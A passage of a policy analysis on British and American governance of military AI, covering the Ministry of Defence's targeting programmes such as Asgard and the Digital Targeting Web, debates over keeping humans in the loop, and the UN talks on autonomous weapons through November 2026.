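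The ministry deliberately avoids ruling out ideas at an early stage. It compares AI to electricity, pointing out that nobody planning a major system begins by debating whether electricity will make it unsafe, and that engineers deal with that during design. The comparison fails on the most important point, because electricity does not choose what to attack. But the ministry also denies that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and makes teams of people and machines its default.

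Five ethical principles accompany the standard: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They apply to all of the ministry's AI, including software that only recommends targets. The most practical rule comes under responsibility. A "duty holder", the person answerable for an activity that could endanger life, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches its risks. A duty holder who followed this rule could have refused the model that scored the bakery until somebody supplied newer images.

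### Who answers for AI risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Joint Service Publication 936, turns the principles into instructions for projects. It relies on a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of the ministry, whom teams must involve when planning how to comply. Another nominated person must ensure that everyone working with AI there is qualified to do so. Every major organisation in the ministry had appointed such an officer by the time of a 2025 progress report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

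Naming people in advance is a sensible response to the worry about a responsibility gap, but these officers oversee compliance and do not approve strikes. After the bakery attack, an inquiry could ask the senior officer whether anyone had assessed the model's risks. The chain of command would still be responsible for the decision to allow 24 seconds per building.

The directive is also less strict than it appears. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This leeway is reasonable for a payroll program, but the note does not exclude targeting systems from it.

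Under the directive, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and there is no list of forbidden systems. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that engineers and commanders can make a given concept acceptable. The campaign group Article 36 takes the opposite approach, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, no matter how carefully the weapons are built or supervised.

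### "Proceed with Caution" and the reply

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It had heard significant concerns about whether forces could use such weapons lawfully, and it concluded that accountability could not pass to machines. It also found human control hard to define, since this depends on the operator's training, how transparent the system is, and where and for how long a force uses it. The government agreed about accountability but was less willing to accept specific obligations:

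| What the committee wanted | The government's reply, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Annual figures for spending on military AI | Called them extremely hard to produce, because AI is mixed into larger programmes |
| Operators trained well enough to override a weapon | Agreed, and was considering licences for military AI operators |
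| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Accepted that a "material" change would call for a new review, but set no threshold |
| British leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command and communications | Repeated its promise of human political control, without backing a ban |
| An ethics panel that also examines autonomous weapons | Considered this already within the panel's remit |

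The UK Government feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the basis for a ban. It also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do at one stage of its life and ignored the controls at other stages, so a ban might cover a weapon whose autonomous functions nobody ever switched on. This is a fair criticism of that wording, but officials could write a definition that depends on how forces use a weapon. Without one, it is very hard for Parliament to check whether the Government has kept its promise about fully autonomous weapons.

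The legal reviews in the table come from Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the article that gave the campaign group Article 36 its name. The article requires Britain to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a weapon that keeps learning, the word "material" raises the same difficulty as the American phrase "substantially differ".

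Good reviews need people who can question a supplier's claims. The committee found that the ministry offered AI specialists about half of what commercial companies paid. The government conceded that it might not be able to compete directly on pay, but hoped that the work itself would attract people. The committee also warned that a supplier's training data may not be open to inspection.

The government had described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee replied that it had not yet found this to be the case.

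### The ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. A senior civil servant chairs the panel, and its role is only advisory. In 2022 its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who regards the responsibility gap as a reason not to use lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry disclosed that the panel had played no part in its policy on autonomous weapons, although the panel included critics who could have seriously challenged the ministry on the subject.

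The government told the Lords that the panel's terms already covered such weapons, but this does not show that anyone asked the panel about them. The ministry published minutes, as it had promised. The panel reportedly last met in December 2025, just before the ministry awarded its largest group of contracts for targeting software.

### Asgard

Those contracts were for Project Asgard, a network that links the Army's sensors, targeting software and weapons. The ministry announced it in October 2024, and soldiers tried a prototype during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. According to an account quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, software from the German company Helsing identified targets and passed them to a program called PRIISM for legal review, estimates of harm to civilians and the choice of weapon. The weapons included a one-way attack drone with a range of 250 kilometres.

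General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army and a member of the ethics panel in 2022, said that a process that might once have taken hours or even days now took seconds or minutes. A lawyer can clear a target in seconds only if most of the legal work is already done, for example through a rule that any rocket launcher in a certain empty district is a lawful target. Such rules can be sound, but someone has to keep checking that the district is still empty.

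In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will compete for Asgard work over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* lists military AI firms such as Anduril and Helsing, older defence companies such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and others including BT and Deloitte. The work covers the "decide" part of the ministry's sequence of sense, decide, effect. Two of its five areas are "accelerators", software that shortens the time from data to decision, and data integration, which includes checking data and recording where each item came from. After Minab, data integration may be the more valuable of the two, because a system that tracked the age and origin of its entries could have shown that the record of the school was old.

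Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". The evidence does not show that this is inevitable. If software finds images faster than an analyst can, the analyst could use some of the time saved to study them. Whether that happens depends on how many targets commanders expect. The ministry did not respond when Computer Weekly asked what it was doing to prevent greater civilian casualties.

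The Asgard prototype kept a human in the loop. But the i Paper, quoted by Drone Wars UK, reported that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. Human oversight of Asgard is therefore a policy choice, which ministers could change without rebuilding the system.

### The Digital Targeting Web

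Asgard will feed into the Digital Targeting Web, which the government's Strategic Defence Review announced in 2025 as part of a plan to make the forces ten times more lethal within a decade. The Web will connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the services. In an example from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon within reach. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the Web itself in 2027.

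The *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the ministry wants from industry. The software must find targets automatically and present them to users. One guiding principle, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for processes that run at machine speed and audit records that nobody can alter. The ministry also requires that humans "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The ministry presumably meant the reverse, since the accompanying scenario has human operators checking the AI's output, but the error matters because the document specifies what companies should build.

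The requirements also envisage automatic reviews of every software update, so that duty holders do not have to depend on long assurance procedures. These reviews could catch faults that a yearly inspection would miss, but the duty holder would be relying on one program to check another.

Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, assessed progress on 3 November in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. He concludes that the foundations are strong but that gaps remain in carrying out the plan. He wants the Web's leaders to have more authority and money, the ministry to publish its technical standards, and the forces to test the connections at a realistic scale. This is more encouraging than RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, which warned in October 2025 that the delivery targets could prove "more aspirational than assured". Only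 one of Sylvia's eight main recommendations concerns assurance, and it asks the ministry to balance assurance with pace. He mostly assesses whether Britain can build the Web, but even a working Web could give its users too little time to refuse a target.

### "Human by exception"

RUSI had raised that problem in August. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) quoted slides that the Web's team had shown to industry in March. One strategic principle was "automation by default, human by exception". In slides released to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, the wording was "autonomous by default, human by exception".

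Automation could mean that software copies coordinates from one system to another, a task that a tired officer does badly. Autonomy, as Britain's defence laboratory defines it, means that AI determines a course of action. Under either version, people would step in only in cases flagged as exceptional, and software would probably do most of the flagging. A person might then never have seen the old record of the school at Minab.

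Another principle on the March slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and his colleagues object that safeguards are extra steps, which by their nature slow a process down. The principle can be read more charitably, because some checks save time later. An officer with an up-to-date list of protected sites, for example, needn't research each building during a battle. But a safeguard also has to be able to stop a strike, and a rule that safeguards must accelerate tempo doesn't allow for that.

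Leonardo, one of the 26 Asgard suppliers, was among the sponsors of the RUSI paper, although RUSI states that it keeps its independence. The paper's criticism is more striking because it comes from people who want the Web to succeed. It also reports that several practitioners doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

Much of the pressure comes from the number of targets. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day. One officer reviewing them around the clock would have 29 seconds for each, while twenty officers on duty at all times would have nearly ten minutes. The volume alone therefore does not rule out a proper review, but the ministry would have to pay for the reviewers. The RUSI paper predicts that authority for most strikes in a major war will pass to mid-level or even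 junior commanders. Ministers, who became used to overseeing individual strikes against terrorists, would then be blamed for decisions they had not seen.

The paper also describes a drone that investigates a target detected by a satellite and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved. The satellite, drone and gun are separate machines, and none identifies, selects and attacks a target alone. An official definition could have settled whether the 2022 standard applies to the three together.

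### The case for removing the human

Armed Forces Minister Al Carns argued in May 2026 that Britain should be able to remove the human, and claimed this was consistent with existing policy. Defence officials were then discussing whether to lift the rule that humans always choose targets, and one of them told the *Financial Times*, as Semafor reported, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

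Carns was right if he meant only that the 2022 policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer can meet its standard by setting a weapon's limits in advance, but the policy doesn't allow that officer's control to be removed as well, if that is what he meant. His claim also seems inconsistent with the officials' discussion of lifting a restriction, since there would be no restriction to lift if policy already let machines choose targets. The officials may have meant an internal rule. The ministry's own requirements for the Web, published the same year, include a human in the loop.

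Britain must obey the law even if its enemies do not, so the official's remark is a poor argument on its own. Jamming is a better argument, because when Russian jamming cuts the link to a Ukrainian drone, the drone either finishes the attack alone or is wasted. But this mainly supports letting a drone complete an attack on a target that a person has already picked, and is a weaker reason for letting the drone pick the target itself, especially in a town.

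Drone Wars UK calls the British standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a slight exaggeration, because the policy would forbid releasing a weapon with no limits on what it attacks or for how long. But the policy does little to constrain ministers if its wording lets them either keep or remove the human. The ministry could answer the criticism by publishing examples of systems it had rejected or changed because of the policy.

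In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson also call for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the forces put AI into use. They point out that the government's investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and that Britain depends on American technology that some policymakers fear Washington could switch off. In August Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI. Real combat data is scarce and valuable, but a model trained on data from the open country of eastern Ukraine may perform badly among the farms and suburbs of another region. Mandatory testing would help reveal such weaknesses before the model is used in a war.

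### How the British and American standards differ

The programme does not openly contradict the policy, mainly because the policy permits so much. The clearer conflict is within the programme, which requires humans to be kept in the loop but also has a principle of involving them by exception. In practice, the Estonian prototype kept a human in the loop, and the argument so far is about what ministers might allow next. The Prime Minister's call in November for people always to keep control of AI makes their decision harder to predict.

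Britain's standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon backs its standard with a definition and a senior review. Britain has no published equivalent of either, and relies on legal review of every new weapon and on officials judging each case. British critics therefore have to ask whether someone's involvement was appropriate, and a minister can say yes to that much more easily than to the question American critics can ask, which is whether a particular missile went through senior review.

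Britain's approach handles software that only advises better than the American directive, which does not cover it. The UK Government has promised meaningful human control of all its AI-enabled military systems throughout their life. On paper, that standard applies even to a program that ranks buildings as possible targets for a British officer but does not fire weapons.

The two approaches may soon apply to the same strike. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the Web to pass British targeting data directly to allied weapons. A British program could then flag a launcher for an American missile to attack, and the two governments would need to agree beforehand whose officer must be able to veto the attack.

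## International talks and the conduct of rivals

British and American officials who want looser control over weapons often point to Russia and China. One British official remarked that adversaries won't care about a human in the loop, and the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites rivals' progress in AI. The full argument has three premises: rivals will let machines choose and attack targets without a person's approval, a force that does this will beat one that doesn't, and no agreement could restrain rivals because nobody could check whether they were keeping it. If all three are true, a country that insists on human approval will lose to rivals that don't.

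### What Russia and China do

Both countries have publicly demonstrated drone swarms, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It also lists Russia's Lancet attack drone, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Israel's Harpy among autonomous weapons. The list doesn't show how crews use them, and a drone that can lock on to a tank may still be attacking the tank its operator chose.

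Reports differ on how far people still control AI-assisted weapons in battle. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) is too sweeping in stating that people still remotely control those used in Ukraine and Gaza, since the Bumblebee drone finishes its attacks on its own. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but not on a large scale. This evidence does not show that the Russian army generally lets AI choose targets. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat record to examine.

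Russia's and China's official positions are closer to British and American policy than the argument suggests. At a September 2026 meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said human control was important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. British and American policies leave nearly as much discretion over its form. China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2018 position paper defined these as weapons that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

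The first premise is probably true of some weapons. But a Chinese planner could say the same about the United States, because its rules permit autonomous weapons after review and its defence secretary has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Whether less control makes a better weapon

Removing the person from the decision helps when a missile is seconds from a ship, or when jamming has cut the link to a drone. British and American rules already allow for both cases. The benefit is smaller elsewhere. Suppose software finds a launcher in ten seconds, an officer reviews it for two minutes and a missile takes eight minutes to arrive. Removing the officer shortens the process by about a fifth. That matters if the launcher drives off after nine minutes. But if the search used to take an hour, automating it saved far more time without removing the officer.

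Less checking also has military drawbacks, because a weapon that picks the wrong target may hit its own side, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

Officials who invoke speed also face a legal objection. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast method, and so shortens its own time for checking, cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This objection applies to a commander who wants 3,000 targets a day, but not to a crew that has no choice about how quickly it must respond to an incoming missile.

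### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Nuclear treaties relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a detector that distinguished the missiles by their neutron emissions. Software has no equivalent test. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can be the same machine with a different setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the results would convince all experts.

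The more a government could gain by cheating, the better verification has to be. Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking a limit undetected and lose 40 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. If the forbidden weapon would win a war and was worth 1,000, the chance would have to be above 96 per cent to deter cheating. The third premise is therefore strongest if the second is true, and weak verification may be enough for weapons that bring only a modest advantage.

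Some limits are also easier to check than others. Examining a missile would not show whether it complies with a limit on how long it may search. Violations of a ban on weapons that hunt people would leave more evidence, including victims and captured drones that engineers could examine. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Governments can also exchange information voluntarily, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as a way to reduce risk when formal limits cannot be achieved. American delegates proposed such exchanges on autonomous weapons in September.

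Together, the premises support the existing exceptions for ships' defences and jammed drones, but they do not support removing people from the choice of targets in general.

### The draft rules in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2021, Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations on a ban. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which found little support.

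An expert group then spent three years on a draft that separates banned weapons from regulated ones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of that draft, would bar states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States could use others under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the British and American standards. Officers should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. Releasing hundreds of missiles over a province for a month, with no cap on attacks, would not meet these requirements.

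Most of what the draft prohibits is already illegal. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two rules that would go further. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of commuters later that day, and the weapon might not detect the change. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but the negotiators dropped it.

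The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cited diplomats who said that the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions, and that the American position had hardened over six months. The United States formally approached at least six governments for support. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that important paragraphs had been removed. The French delegate listed missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission. The December draft had covered both, and they are the rules that would matter most for a weapon that keeps learning.

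### British and American positions and votes

In 2023 the United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed in committee by 164 votes to 5 (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). China abstained. Earlier that year, however, the State Department had told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they meant.

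By November 2025 the United States had turned against the UN committee resolution that looked towards future negotiations, while Britain voted for it. The resolution passed by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution about military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024.

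Britain's position has been harder to determine. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the draft ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for not joining them. A year later the British delegate welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, a request consistent with either wanting a treaty or hoping to avoid one.

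The US government stated its position more clearly in a working paper of 4 November, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratified it and those that did not, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. The point about updating is reasonable, but spending five more years on the rules weakens the argument that they would be faster to adopt.

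### The November 2026 outcome

The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating new rules. Talks ran past the scheduled end, and on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but did not commit to making it binding. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the expert group may recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

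The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the week's obstruction. The result is a compromise between the two camps, since the United States got neither the five years it wanted nor a guarantee that the rules would be voluntary. But either the United States or Russia can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

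Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. Britain joined that treaty and the later one on cluster munitions, and the United States joined neither, so a similar split is possible here. The best evidence for the argument from rivals' conduct also comes from the landmine treaty. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, decided to leave. A ban without the main military powers may reduce how often its members use a weapon, but the members that feel most threatened may leave.

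### The Political Declaration and the summits

The voluntary agreements are broader than the UN talks, which concern weapons and leave out most advisory software. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense described it as a set of best practices, drawn from Pentagon policy, for all military uses of AI. These include testing, auditable methods, training against automation bias and the ability to switch a system off. More than 50 states, including Britain, have endorsed the declaration.

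The Hague meeting was also the first of three summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 governments supported its call to action, and a similar number backed a "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

| Document | Britain | United States | China | Russia |
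|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | No |
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | No |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Endorsed | No | No | No |

Human Rights Watch criticises these documents for using abstract language about "responsibility", which may obscure duties that states already have. The Pentagon could have endorsed every line of its declaration and still struck the school at Minab, because the declaration does not specify how recent a targeting photograph must be. The declaration gives allies a shared checklist but has done little to restrain rivals who never signed it. The American refusal at A Coruña also weakens the claim that only rivals are blocking common rules.

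### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made the most progress on nuclear launch. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The two countries and France then jointly committed to "human control and involvement" in terms close to the American ones. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no matching promise.

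The wording of the 2022 promises arguably requires a person to be involved in the warning as well as the launch, because an early-warning algorithm informs the decision. A president who acted alone on a machine's report would still satisfy the 2024 statement. Neither commitment specifies how much time the person must have or what other evidence must be available, although time and evidence both affect crisis stability. Outsiders also cannot check what software a nuclear command uses. The promises are political, so a later government can drop them, but the Senate's draft clause would put the American promise on launch decisions into law.

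In 2025 a General Assembly committee voted on a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain, the United States, France and Russia voted against. The three Western governments could vote no without breaking their promises, because the resolution covered command and communication systems as well as launch decisions. But they passed up a chance to turn their own policy into a commitment that more than a hundred other states would hold them to. The first version of the Political Declaration included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

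### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

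As announced, the compact covers military use only by implication. None of its four subjects is specific to weapons or targeting, and Burnham's stated worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. Read literally, though, "always" includes armed forces, which would be hard to reconcile with Al Carns's argument in May for being able to remove the human. The G20 includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey, so the governments most resistant to a weapons treaty would take part in the negotiations and could insist on an exemption for defence.

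The compact's part on incidents would be the clearest test of whether it applied to armed forces. If it did, a government that had struck a school after using AI targeting software would have to disclose what went wrong. The Pentagon has so far declined to do that for the school strike in Minab.
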